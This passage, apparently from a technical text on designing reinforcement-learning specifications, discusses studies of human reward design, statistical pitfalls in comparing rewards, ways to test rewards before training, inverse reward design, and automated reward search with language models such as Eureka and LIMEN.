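Booth and colleagues traced most of the invalid rewards to participants scoring each condition by how good it seemed, without working out what the scores would add up to over time. This happened in 83% of the sessions. Only 30% mentioned accumulation. Participant P23 did, and warned that rewarding the agent for being hungry but not thirsty would keep it at the water. P23's own reward nevertheless gave 0.5 for that condition, and with food and water in opposite corners, the agent's best policy under that reward is to stay hungry. Another participant, P28, decided to "just assign some arbitrary small value" for one of the four numbers.

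The study also tested for overfitting by retraining agents on every reward each participant had tried, using all three algorithms at standard settings. A participant counted as having overfit if, with at least one algorithm, an earlier reward produced over 20,000 more fed steps than the submitted one across 5,000 episodes, or more than four extra per episode. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfit.

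In the most striking case, P20 replaced a reward of −0.1 / 0.1 / −0.1 / 1 with −5 / 15 / 5 / 100. With DDQN, fed steps per episode fell from 28 to 0.2. The two rewards differ mostly in scale. Multiplying a reward by 100 does not change the best policy, but it makes a neural network's updates much larger.

The 68% figure may overstate how common overfitting was. The researchers chose the threshold themselves. Someone who had tried four rewards also faced nine comparisons (three earlier rewards with three algorithms), and any of these could exceed the threshold partly by luck. By a stricter measure, which averaged over all three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants had overfit. The bonus also depended only on the combination a participant submitted, so participants had no reason to care how their rewards worked with other algorithms. The 53% with invalid rewards is a more worrying result, because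 a better algorithm cannot fix a reward whose best policy is wrong.

The evidence comes from one small grid world and a single hour per person. "Expert" included anyone who had passed an in-depth course on reinforcement learning, and all but one of the participants were students. Professionals with weeks to spend might find more of their mistakes, but they would also have far more than four numbers to set, often without an agreed task metric.

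A newer study used a harder task and more experienced people. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners with master's degrees or doctorates to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a task in which a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad. The practitioners did not train any agents, but watched pairs of video clips in which an expert had marked the better landing, and adjusted the weights until their reward seemed to agree with the expert.

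Five of the participants saw only the return that their weights gave each clip. They made 50 adjustments on average, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad 20% of the time. The standard error was also 20 points, as it would be if one participant's agents nearly always succeeded and the other four participants' agents nearly always failed. The other six participants also saw a score for how well their reward's ranking of the clips matched the expert's, and their agents succeeded 63% of the time. With groups this small, the size of the score's benefit is very uncertain, but making an average of 50 revisions did not guarantee a usable reward.

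### The best of thirty candidates

A designer who tries more candidates has a better chance of including a good one, but also more chances to be fooled. Suppose 30 rewards all lead to a true success rate of 50%, and each measurement is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. (Testing an agent on 25 episodes gives an error of this size, even before counting differences between training runs.) The highest of 30 normally distributed errors is on average 2.04 standard deviations above zero, so the apparent winner will show a success rate of about

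50 + 2.04 × 10 ≈ 70%

The designer has improved nothing, but appears to have gained 20 points. Averaging several measurements per candidate reduces the illusion without removing it:

| Equally good candidates | Apparent best, one measurement each | Apparent best, average of four each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 60% | 55% |
| 10 | 65% | 58% |
| 30 | 70% | 60% |
| 100 | 75% | 63% |

Noise can also hide a real improvement. If one of the 30 rewards has a true success rate of 60% and the rest stay at 50%, the better one scores highest only about 18% of the time. With four measurements each, it wins about half the time, but this takes four times the compute. Retraining the winner with new seeds gives an unbiased estimate of its score. But, as *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes, it does not show whether the designer discarded a better candidate in the first round.

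This happened in Booth and colleagues' experiment. At γ = 0.8, they picked the best of the 5,196 rewards based on ten runs of each. When they trained 1,000 agents on that reward, the agents averaged 44 fed steps per episode. Agents trained on the disguised task metric from the earlier table averaged 54, although that metric had not been among the top three rewards at this setting.

Training results can be far from a bell curve. In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) trained DQN 250 times on Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, with identical settings. About 70% of the runs had an average return near 20, and the other 30% had one near 250. The mean was about 89, but hardly any runs had a return close to that.

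A designer who trains three agents with this set-up has a 34% chance of seeing three failures and a 22% chance of seeing at least two successes. The designer would probably give up on the specification after three failures and keep it after two or more successes, even though the specification is the same in both cases.

Patterson and colleagues also measured how often such noise leads to wrong conclusions. They ran four algorithms on six small tasks, with 250 runs for every combination of settings, to establish the true order of the algorithms. Then they simulated 10,000 research papers that tuned each algorithm using far fewer runs, and counted how often a paper got the order wrong:

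| Task | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

The experiment compared algorithms, but the same statistics apply when a designer compares rewards or observations. The error rates differ so much between tasks that no fixed number of runs is safe for all of them. They also depend on how much the candidates' scores differ. Late in a project, when each revision changes the score by only a few points, three runs are often too few to show which version is better.

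### Changes that only help together

Even a designer with perfect measurements can get stuck by changing one thing at a time. Imagine a robot that delivers parcels in a busy corridor. The task metric is the percentage of parcels that arrive on time without the robot bumping into anyone. The designer is considering a sensor that detects people nearby and a penalty for passing too close to them. The numbers are invented:

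| | Old reward | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Without sensor | 60% | 45% |
| With sensor | 55% | 80% |

Adding only the sensor lowers the score because the extra input slows learning and the reward gives the robot little reason to use it. Adding only the penalty lowers the score more, because the robot cannot detect when it is near someone, so it moves slowly everywhere and delivers late. With both changes, the robot slows down only around people.

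A designer who starts at 60% and tests each change separately will reject both and never discover that together they score 80%. If the effects added up, the combination would score 60 − 5 − 15 = 40%, so it would seem not worth testing.

Testing every combination shows how choices interact, but the number of designs soon becomes too large to test. With five yes-or-no choices, changing one at a time from the starting point requires testing 6 designs, while trying every combination requires 32. With 15 choices, the numbers are 16 and 32,768. Designers therefore need some idea of which choices are likely to interact. Two obvious pairs are a new observation and a reward that depends on it, and a finer action and the decision interval.

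### Tuning the reward and the algorithm together

The best-studied interaction of this kind is between the reward and the learning algorithm's settings. Dierkes and colleagues first mapped it for Lunar Lander. They paired one reward weight with one setting at a time, tried every combination of 100 values of each, and trained ten agents with PPO for each combination. The best weight for distance to the landing pad depended strongly on the settings. The best weight for speed depended on them less, and the best weight for tilting hardly depended on them.

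They then used an automatic search to tune the reward weights, the algorithm's settings or both, with the same computing budget each time. Besides PPO, they used SAC, another common algorithm for continuous actions. The table shows median scores on the task metric for some of their experiments. Higher is better, except for Lunar Lander, where the metric is landing time.

| Task and algorithm | Neither tuned | Reward only | Settings only | Both |
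|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 273 | 287 | 265 | 234 |
| Ant (four-legged walker), PPO | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Wiping a table with a robot arm, SAC | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |

The Lunar Lander result is the closest to the parcel robot example. Tuning the reward alone made landings slower, tuning the settings alone helped slightly, and tuning both helped most. But landing times varied a lot, so this is weak evidence that a designer who tunes one at a time can get stuck. In the two humanoid experiments, a designer working on one at a time would have made progress, because tuning either one alone helped, although tuning both helped more.

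The experiments do not show how well such a designer would have done by alternating between tuning the reward and retuning the settings for it. This might have done nearly as well as joint tuning. It is also unclear how much a person could gain from the result, since one search used as much computation as 80 full training runs with SAC or 133 with PPO. The larger number of choices did little to slow an automatic search, though. In almost all cases, the joint search had caught up with the better of the two separate searches after about a third of its budget.

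*Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) examined only the algorithm's settings, on two simple control tasks, and found almost no complex interactions between those settings. If this holds more widely, a designer can adjust the learning rate and the other settings fairly independently, and should save the combined tests for changes to the specification.

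It can be hard to tell whether the reward or the learning algorithm's settings need changing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes an agent that learned to adjust another algorithm's settings. Rescaling its reward looked promising with PPO, but learning was slow and unstable. The researchers suspected that PPO's settings were making its updates too large, so they searched for better settings. Someone judging the rescaled reward only by the first runs might have dropped it.

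Joint tuning can overfit a reward to one algorithm and its settings, so that it works badly with others. *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* found signs of this for entire specifications. Its search covered 15 choices about rewards, observations, actions and training data for power grid control, and trained every candidate with the DDPG algorithm.

The researchers retrained the resulting designs with ten new seeds on two of the grid problems. With DDPG, these designs beat one made by hand. One of the problems was to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading the grid. On that problem, the agent trained with SAC on the new design kept within the grid's limits almost perfectly but was worse at keeping costs down than with any other combination of design and algorithm they tested. A team that expects to replace its algorithm may therefore do better with a specification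 that scores slightly lower but works with several algorithms.

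## Testing a specification before relying on it

A designer who revises a specification only by training agents finds its faults slowly. Some useful tests need no training at all, so it makes sense to start with those:

| Test | Training runs needed | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Rank a few episodes and compare the order with the reward's totals | None | Reward gap |
| Solve a small version of the problem exactly | None | Reward gap, sometimes interface gap |
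| Compare the trained agent with a simple scripted policy | One or more | Reward gap or learning gap |
| Train again with new seeds, another algorithm and other layouts | Many | Mostly learning gap |

### Ranking episodes on paper

Suppose a self-driving car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and loses 3 points if it crashes. A car that arrives earns 10 points, one that crashes halfway earns 5 − 3 = 2, and one that stays parked earns 0. Almost anyone would rather leave the car parked than have it crash, but crashing halfway earns more points than staying parked.

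With a penalty of 50 points, crashing halfway earns −45, and the three outcomes are in the right order. But the car's choice is usually between staying parked and taking some risk of a crash. If it crashes halfway on a fraction p of its trips, its average total is

10(1 − p) − 45p = 10 − 55p

This is zero, the same as for staying parked, when p is about 18%. So under this reward, driving is better than staying parked unless the car crashes more than once every 50 kilometres. At 1 point per kilometre, the break-even distance per crash in kilometres always equals the penalty in points, so a designer who would accept at most one crash per million kilometres needs a penalty of a million points.

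The designer should repeat the calculation with the discount factor that the agent will train with. Suppose the car travels at 36 km/h, makes one decision per second and has γ = 0.99. Seen from the start of the trip, a crash after 5 kilometres is 500 steps away. The progress before it is worth 0.99 points and the 50-point penalty only 0.33, so crashing beats staying parked again. (The penalty weighs more as the crash gets closer, so a car that can still brake may avoid it.)

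In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied these tests to published rewards, without discounting. They reviewed 19 papers, examined ten closely and could calculate the totals for nine. Seven of the nine rewards gave a higher total for crashing halfway than for staying parked. Under all nine, even the most cautious, driving would score higher than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. The estimates are rough and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, but neither point accounts for a factor of 2,000.

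The comparisons belong to a list of eight checks:

| Check | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include hints about how to drive? | Yes in 13 of 19 |
| Does it rank episodes differently from people? | Yes in 7 of 9 |
| Does it accept too much risk? | Yes in 9 of 9 |
| Do trained agents exploit a loophole? | No blatant cases, but one car kept to the middle of a racetrack instead of taking the best line |
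| Does it leave out an outcome that matters? | No count |
| Does it count the same outcome twice? | No count |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes in 8 of 8 |
| Did the paper omit part of the specification? | Yes in 9 of 10 |

A specification that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, although hints are acceptable if the designer can show that they are safe. Failing any of the other four is a warning sign. For example, a reward that ignores passenger comfort does not penalise jerky driving, and one that penalises both crashes and repair costs counts damage to the car twice.

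All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted a weighted sum until the agent drove satisfactorily. Knox and colleagues suspect that this is why they saw no blatant loopholes, since a designer who sees a car driving in circles will fix the reward. A reward that accepts too many crashes is harder to notice, because a car that crashes looks like one that needs more training. Knox and colleagues consider trial and error appropriate for tuning a separate shaping term, and when an agent's behaviour changes the designer's mind about what counts as success. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeated their complaint that driving projects pay too little attention to reward design.

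One objection is that a realistic crash penalty can make learning fail. An untrained car crashes constantly, so it may learn to stay parked and never get the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. Knox also warns about clipping, the common practice of limiting every reward to a fixed range in the learning software. If that range is −1 to 1, a million-point penalty is reduced to 1 point.

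### Scoring the agreement

A reward can rank some episodes correctly and others wrongly, so a designer may want a score for the whole set. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks several episodes from best to worst, and the designer ranks the same episodes by return. The coefficient is Kendall's rank correlation between the two orders:

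coefficient = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only by return, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. Without ties, the formula reduces to (P − Q)/(P + Q).

Here are four outcomes for the car, with three possible crash penalties:

| Outcome, from best to worst | Total with penalty 3 | Total with penalty 50 | Total with penalty 1,000 |
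|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crashes on one trip in ten (average) | 9.2 | 4.5 | −90.5 |
| Crashes halfway | 2 | −45 | −995 |
| **Coefficient** | **0.33** | **0.67** | **1** |

Four outcomes make six pairs. With a penalty of 50, five pairs are in the right order and one is wrong, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. This is fairly high even though the misordered pair determines whether an unsafe car should drive at all. With a penalty of 1,000, the coefficient is 1, but one crash per 1,000 kilometres is still acceptable under the reward. To find that fault, the designer would have to add a safer driver to the list, such as one who crashes on one trip in 500.

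A designer can test a reward with potential-based shaping included if all the episodes start from the same state and run to their end, because the shaping then does not change the coefficient. If a clip stops partway, the potential of its last state stays in the total reward and can change how the clips rank.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners on the grid with food and water. Participants had to pick which of two reward functions better matched an expert's ranking of 12 episodes. When they saw only the reward functions and the ranked episodes, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and to 95% when a plot of the two rankings was added. Their average rating of the mental workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient and to 1.83 with both the coefficient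 and the plot.

The test conditions were favourable. The "expert" ranking came from the task metric, so it contained no mistakes, and the researchers did not count the time a real expert would need to produce it. Participants also only had to choose between two finished rewards. In Muslimani and colleagues' later Lunar Lander study, participants set the weights themselves, and those with the coefficient still made 44 adjustments on average.

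The number of episodes needed probably depends on the task. On the food-and-water grid, coefficients from 12 episodes agreed closely with those from 1,200. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, used the coefficient to predict which rewards would train better racing agents, and needed about 100 pairwise judgements before its predictions were clearly better than guessing. A full ranking of 12 episodes contains 66 pairs, so the two results are closer than they look.

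The episodes should also differ from one another, because similar drives cannot show what the reward favours elsewhere. Muslimani and colleagues took theirs from agents partly trained on different rewards. If no recordings exist, a person can compare imagined episodes. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes such episodes by a few totals, such as the number of critically ill patients and the strictness of a lockdown. Rewards learned from comparing imagined episodes matched the person's goal about as well as rewards learned from real episodes, even though some of the imagined ones could never happen.

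### Solving a small version exactly

A ranking covers only the episodes someone thought to include, and an agent may find others. If the problem is small enough, the designer can compute the best policy under the written reward and check how that policy behaves. The standard method is value iteration, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains as the Bellman optimality equation turned into an update rule.

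The program starts with a value of 0 for every state. In each sweep, it calculates the expected sum of the reward and the discounted value of the next state for every action in every state, using the values from the previous sweep. It then sets each state's value to the highest sum among its actions. Each sweep reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so the values approach the solution of the equation.

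The designer runs this twice, once with the task metric as the reward and once with the written reward. Take the can-collecting robot again, with γ = 0.9 and a written reward that counts cans but forgets rescues:

| Sweep | Metric: value of high / low battery | Best action on low | Written reward: value of high / low battery | Best action on low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 / 1 | Wait | 3 / 1.5 | Search |
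| 2 | 4.8 / 2.7 | Recharge | 5.03 / 3.53 | Search |
| 3 | 6.38 / 4.32 | Recharge | 6.85 / 5.35 | Search |
| Limit | 20.69 / 18.62 | Recharge | 23.25 / 21.75 | Search |

The two policies give different actions when the battery is low, so the designer has found the reward gap of 0.5 without training anything. Comparing the policies' scores on the task metric is better than comparing their actions, because two different policies can be equally good.

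Booth and colleagues used this method to check the rewards in their study of 30 designers. They solved each problem with the designer's own discount factor, so the check also covered faults caused by a poor choice of γ. Many of those rewards failed only in the hardest layouts, so a small version should include the hardest layout the designer can think of.

Value iteration assumes that the agent observes the full state, so it cannot reveal a missing observation. In a very small problem, such as the can-collecting robot without a battery gauge, the designer can find the interface gap by scoring every policy that the agent's real observations allow.

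The method needs the transition probabilities and quickly becomes impractical as the number of states grows. If a state consists of ten quantities with ten levels each, there are 10 billion possible states. Larger problems therefore have to be simplified first, which may remove the part that contains the fault.

### Tests after training

The score of a trained agent reflects all three gaps at once. A scripted policy can help to separate them, even a crude one such as "recharge when the battery is low, otherwise search", provided it uses only the agent's own observations and actions. Suppose the script beats the agent on the task metric. If the script also has the higher return, the algorithm failed to find a policy that the reward favours, which is a learning fault. If the agent has the higher return, the reward is at fault. (This test has also exposed faulty rewards in published benchmarks.)

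*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) uses scripts to explain a failure that looked like a loophole. An agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It earned a reward for reaching the goal and points for relieving three simulated needs, for example by picking something up. In some runs, Metoyer added an action that reset the needs directly. PPO solved the task with 71 of 80 seeds without this action, but with only 2 of 80 when the action was available.

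Resetting the needs earned less than reaching the goal, so higher reward does not explain the behavior. Relieving needs could never earn more than 0.75 points in an episode. Metoyer wrote solutions for 200 layouts, and with the extra action available, the best solution for each layout earned at least 1.46 points. Value iteration on a smaller grid gave a similar result. The best policy used the extra action once or twice and still reached the goal.

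The agents had therefore failed to learn the behaviour that the reward favoured, and their policies had stayed close to random. Their limited view of the grid is unlikely to be the cause, because most agents with the same view succeeded when the extra action was absent. Subtracting 0.1 points for each use of the action led to success with every seed. Changing the reward had fixed a learning problem, as it did for the robot arm in the LIMEN experiments.

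Retraining with new seeds shows how much of a result was luck. If a design fails in 30% of runs, the chance that five new runs all succeed is 17%, and the chance that ten do is 3%. Testing each trained agent more times is no substitute for training new ones. In the Lunar Lander study, Muslimani and colleagues judged each reward by 125 landings from only five training runs.

Training agents with a second algorithm shows whether the reward works only with the first. Booth and colleagues trained 30 agents with DDQN and 30 with A2C on a reward of −0.1 / 0.2 / 0.5 / 1 for the food-and-water grid. The DDQN agents averaged about 28 fed steps per episode, and the A2C agents about 3. A difference this large means at least one of the algorithms has a learning gap. If both algorithms find the same bad behaviour and earn a high return from it, the reward is the more likely cause.

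Finally, someone should watch the agent for undesirable behaviour. When it occurs, Knox and colleagues suggest writing a version of the episode changed only enough to remove that behaviour, then comparing the two returns. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably contains a loophole.

The symptoms often suggest where to look first:

| Symptom | Likely fault | Next step |
|---|---|---|
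| High return, poor task score | Reward | Compare a bad episode with a corrected version |
| Low return, and a script earns more | Learning | Change the algorithm's settings or the starting policy |
| Results vary greatly between seeds or algorithms | Learning | Run more seeds, check the scale of the reward |
| Failure under every reward tried | Observations or actions | Add information or finer control in simulation |
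| Success in familiar layouts only | Reward, or too little variety in training | Solve a failed layout exactly |

These are only first guesses. An agent that fails under every reward may have the information it needs, but in a form the algorithm cannot use, in which case the fault is in the learning after all.

### When the goal itself is uncertain

All these tests compare the reward with a task metric or with someone's judgement. If that standard is wrong, a faulty specification can pass every one of them.

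People often disagree about what counts as good behaviour. Ma and colleagues asked ten people who knew the Gran Turismo racing game to judge pairs of agents on how well they won races while following the rules and being good sports. On average, two judges agreed on the better agent 78.5% of the time, so a reward that matched one judge on every pair would have a coefficient of only about 0.57 with another. Driving on real roads involves more people with more varied interests, including passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators.

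Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed treating the written reward as evidence about the goal instead of as its definition. They assume that a designer tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environments the designer had in mind. If w is the written reward and w* the true one, then

P(w | w*) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average return, measured by w*, of an agent that follows w in the training environment. β represents how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the one the designer wrote.

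Suppose a robot trains on maps of dirt and grass, where it loses 1 point for each step, and later encounters lava. The short route takes 5 steps and crosses one patch of lava, while a detour takes 8. The written reward gives lava no special value, so the short route totals −5 and the detour −8, and a robot that maximizes this reward crosses the lava.

But training included no lava, so a reward that gave lava −10 or +10 points would have led to the same behaviour there, and the written reward is no evidence against either value. If −10, 0 and +10 are equally likely, the short route totals −15, −5 or 5, which still averages −5, so maximising the average would again take the robot through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot choose the plan with the best worst case, which here is the detour.

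In the simulations, this kept the robot out of the lava much more reliably than following the written reward did. It also helped when the robot had no lava detector and relied on raw sensor readings. It worked less well when a classifier trained only on familiar kinds of terrain had first labelled the ground.

The same caution makes the robot avoid good surprises. It would detour around the unfamiliar patch even if the patch were a pot of gold, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that it would need to ask the designer in such cases. Their method also requires solving a planning problem during inference, which is slow in large environments, and it assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features.

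The assumption about designers is only partly realistic. Booth and colleagues see support for it in their study, because many of the rewards were right only in easy layouts. But some were wrong even in those layouts, and the method would treat those rewards as evidence for the wrong goal.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes reward design easier by letting the designer write a separate reward for each training environment instead of one that works in all of them. The program then infers a single true reward from the whole set, assuming that the designer's mistakes in different environments are independent. But a designer who misunderstands how rewards add up over time will probably make the same mistake in every environment.

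## Automating the search for a specification

Revising a reward by hand is slow. Participants in Booth and colleagues' study each tried about four reward functions in 55 minutes on a small grid world. Language models can now write reward functions, and a program can train agents on hundreds of them without supervision.

### How the loop works

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, introduced the method with a program of the same name. It works in four steps:

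1. A language model (originally GPT-4) receives a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's code that define its states and actions. It writes 16 reward functions as short programs.
2. Eureka trains an agent on each of them, with the same algorithm and settings every time.
3. It scores the agents on the task metric and keeps the reward function that led to the highest score.
4. The language model receives this reward function with a summary of its training run, and writes 16 new versions.

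A search has five rounds, and Ma, Liang and colleagues ran five searches per task, which adds up to 400 training runs.

Writing rewards in batches guards against broken code. If 80% of the programs crashed, the chance that all 16 in a batch would crash would be 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%. The summary in step 4 shows how the task metric and each term of the reward changed during training. If a penalty for spinning stays near zero, for instance, the language model can make it larger. When the summary included only the task metric, Eureka's scores on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6% on average.

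*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares programs of this kind using a benchmark called BIRD. It shows one round of Eureka on a task where a robot arm has to press a button. The language model wrote eight reward functions, and all eight ran without errors, but the success rates of the agents trained on them ranged from 0% to 89%. Only one agent was trained on each function, so luck may explain part of the difference.

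Eureka's rewards did at least as well as those experts had written for the benchmarks on 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks (83%). The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards, which if anything favoured the experts. Eureka did even better when it started from an expert's reward, even a poor one. Ma, Liang and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them.

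A generated reward's similarity to an expert's is a poor guide to its quality. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the experts' rewards, especially on harder tasks. The BIRD researchers measured the distance between generated rewards and the benchmark's own, ignoring differences due to potential-based shaping. Over five rounds, the distance clearly shrank in 1 of 40 cases and clearly grew in 10. The distance was almost unrelated to how well the agents performed.

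Singh, Lewis and Barto had also searched for the reward whose agents scored highest on a separate measure of fitness, but they considered only combinations of four numbers. A language model can propose a reward program of any form. In both cases, a person has to supply the measure of fitness.

### More elaborate searches

Eureka builds each round on a single winner, so it can get stuck in the same way as a designer who changes one thing at a time. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RF-Agent*, instead keep every reward function in a tree, where each branch is a revision of the reward above it. To decide which branch to revise next, their program calculates a priority for each one:

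priority = (Q − Qₘᵢₙ)/(Qₘₐₓ − Qₘᵢₙ) + λ√(2 ln(N + 1)/n)

Q reflects the scores of the reward and its descendants, n is the number of times the search has visited the branch, and N is the number of times it has visited the parent. (A further term adds the language model's estimate of how promising the reward is.) Suppose one branch has a scaled value of 0.9 after eight visits and another has 0.6 after one. With λ = 0.5, their priorities are 1.28 and 1.67, so the program explores the less-visited branch, but with λ = 0.1 they are 0.98 and 0.81, so it refines the higher-scoring one. The program lowers λ as the search goes on.

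Gao and colleagues compared RF-Agent with Eureka on seven robot tasks, with 80 reward functions per search. A score of 1 means an agent did as well as one trained on the experts' reward, and 0 means it did as well as one trained directly on the task metric. The columns that exclude the cabinet task are calculated from the published scores.

| Language model | Program | Mean over seven tasks | Mean without the cabinet task |
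|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Eureka | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o mini | RF-Agent | 1.70 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4o | Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| GPT-4o | RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 |

The cabinet task strongly affects the average because the experts' reward barely worked there, so any success counts as many times the experts' score. Without that task, RF-Agent's lead is 0.42 with the weaker language model and 0.15 with the stronger one. A careful search may therefore matter less when the language model makes better proposals.

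*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives this some support. It compares six published programs, including Eureka and RF-Agent, all run with a newer language model (Claude Opus 5). Five of the six trained 40 agents per search, and the sixth trained four. REvolve, which keeps several populations of rewards and recombines them, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. None of the other five was consistently better than the rest. The small budget may have hurt RF-Agent's results, since its designers had allowed it 80 reward functions per task, and 512 on harder ones.

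The same researchers tested 30 individual design choices by adding them to existing programs on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- showing the language model the last four turns of its history
- summarising the feedback
- scoring agents by task success
- testing each agent as it was when its return peaked, instead of at the end of training

Even if none of the 30 had any effect, about 0.75 of them (30 × 2.5%) would be expected to look clearly helpful with 95% confidence intervals, so one of the four results may well be due to chance. Many of the choices that made no clear difference had seemed sensible to the people who proposed them, including the BIRD researchers.

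*R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the search among a language model that looks for unusual rewards, one that makes cautious improvements and one that combines the best rewards so far. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) argues that programs like these still mostly pick rewards by trial and error. A language model may also reward something that merely accompanies success, such as a pot's upward speed when the task is to lift the pot.

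### When the reward is not the problem

A search over rewards cannot help much if the agent's observations are the problem. LIMEN, the program in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, therefore has a language model write two functions, one that turns the simulator's state into observations and one that calculates the reward. It tries 30 pairs of functions per search and trains three agents on each pair that passes its initial checks. To keep the pairs varied, it groups them by the number of observations and the complexity of the reward, and keeps the best pair in each group.

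After the search, the researchers trained ten new agents on the winning pair for each task:

| Task | Best success rate in the search | Success rate after retraining | Training steps in the search / in retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object (grid) | not given | 99% | 1 million / 2 million |
| Put one object next to another (grid) | 97% | 99% | 2 million / 4 million |
| Complete several steps across rooms (grid) | 76% | 85% | 5 million / 6 million |
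| Follow a moving target (robot arm) | 67% | 45% | 15 million / 15 million |
| Keep its place when pushed (four-legged robot) | 55% | 48% | 25 million / 25 million |

Success fell by 22 and 7 points on the two robot tasks, where the training length stayed the same. Such a drop is expected after picking the highest of 30 noisy scores. The grid-task agents trained for longer the second time, which may have hidden a similar drop. In a separate test, five more agents per robot task averaged 54% with the arm and 50% with the four-legged robot, so even an average of ten runs is uncertain by several points.

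The researchers also ran searches that could change only the observations or only the reward. On the second and third grid tasks, searching only for rewards led to 19% and 1% success. On the arm task, searching only for observations led to 0%, while searching only for rewards led to 70%. (The paper's later discussion quotes 2%, 4% and 71% for the three reward-only results, but 19%, 1% and 70% come from the retraining with ten seeds.)

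Observations limited performance on the grid tasks. By default, the agent received a 7-by-7 patch of squares around itself as a list of numbers, and had to learn how the objects related to one another. LIMEN's observations often gave the direction and distance to the relevant object and the stage of the task the agent had reached. They could also include objects outside the default view, so some of the gain may have come from new information.

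The arm task was limited by its sparse reward. A joint search reached 45% there, compared with 70% for a search over rewards alone, although in principle it should do at least as well because it could leave the observations unchanged. LIMEN's designers blame the complicated observations that the language model wrote, which contained 174 numbers even for the easiest grid task. A joint search also has to divide its 30 attempts between two problems. A designer who has reason to think that one part of the specification is sound may do better to keep it unchanged and search only for the other.

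Feedback between attempts was essential here. When the language model wrote 30 pairs independently, they averaged 2.1% on the second grid task and 0.8% on the third, and even the best fell far short of LIMEN's result. The BIRD researchers found a weaker effect for rewards alone. With 16 reward functions in total, whether Eureka wrote them all at once or revised them over several rounds made little difference on seven of ten robot-arm tasks. On the other three, writing them all at once did worst. Feedback seems to matter most when the first attempts fail.

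A LIMEN search costs $3 to $11 for the language model and takes one to three hours on a graphics processor for a grid task, or six to seven for a robot task. But a single search can fail. Of five searches on the hardest grid task, two reached 76% and 69%, and three never got above 10%. Someone who ran only one search could easily have concluded that the method could not solve the task.

LIMEN's observations also draw on the simulator's internal state, which may include facts that no sensor on a real machine can supply.

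### High scores for the wrong behaviour

Eureka and LIMEN both optimize a score on the assumption that it measures what the designer wants. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that two of its authors watched 257 clips of trained agents to see what behavior lay behind high scores. They rated whether each agent had completed its task and whether it had done so in the way they expected, which they called naturalness.

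The clips included 67 policies for a simulated humanoid that had to walk or crawl. Nine scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward, but the raters judged them all unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple scripts that made the humanoid hop while facing backwards or rock in place. These scored about as well, so the fault lay in the benchmark's reward, not in the learned policies. The two raters helped run the study and cannot represent people in general, but few people would describe rocking in place as walking.

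Another agent scored well on the reward for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

Pan and colleagues found that larger networks could exploit a faulty reward more thoroughly, and an automated search can also exploit a faulty task metric. The search tries more rewards than a person would and keeps the one that scores highest, even when the high score comes from a flaw in the metric. A person who watched the trained agents after each round might reject such a reward despite its score.

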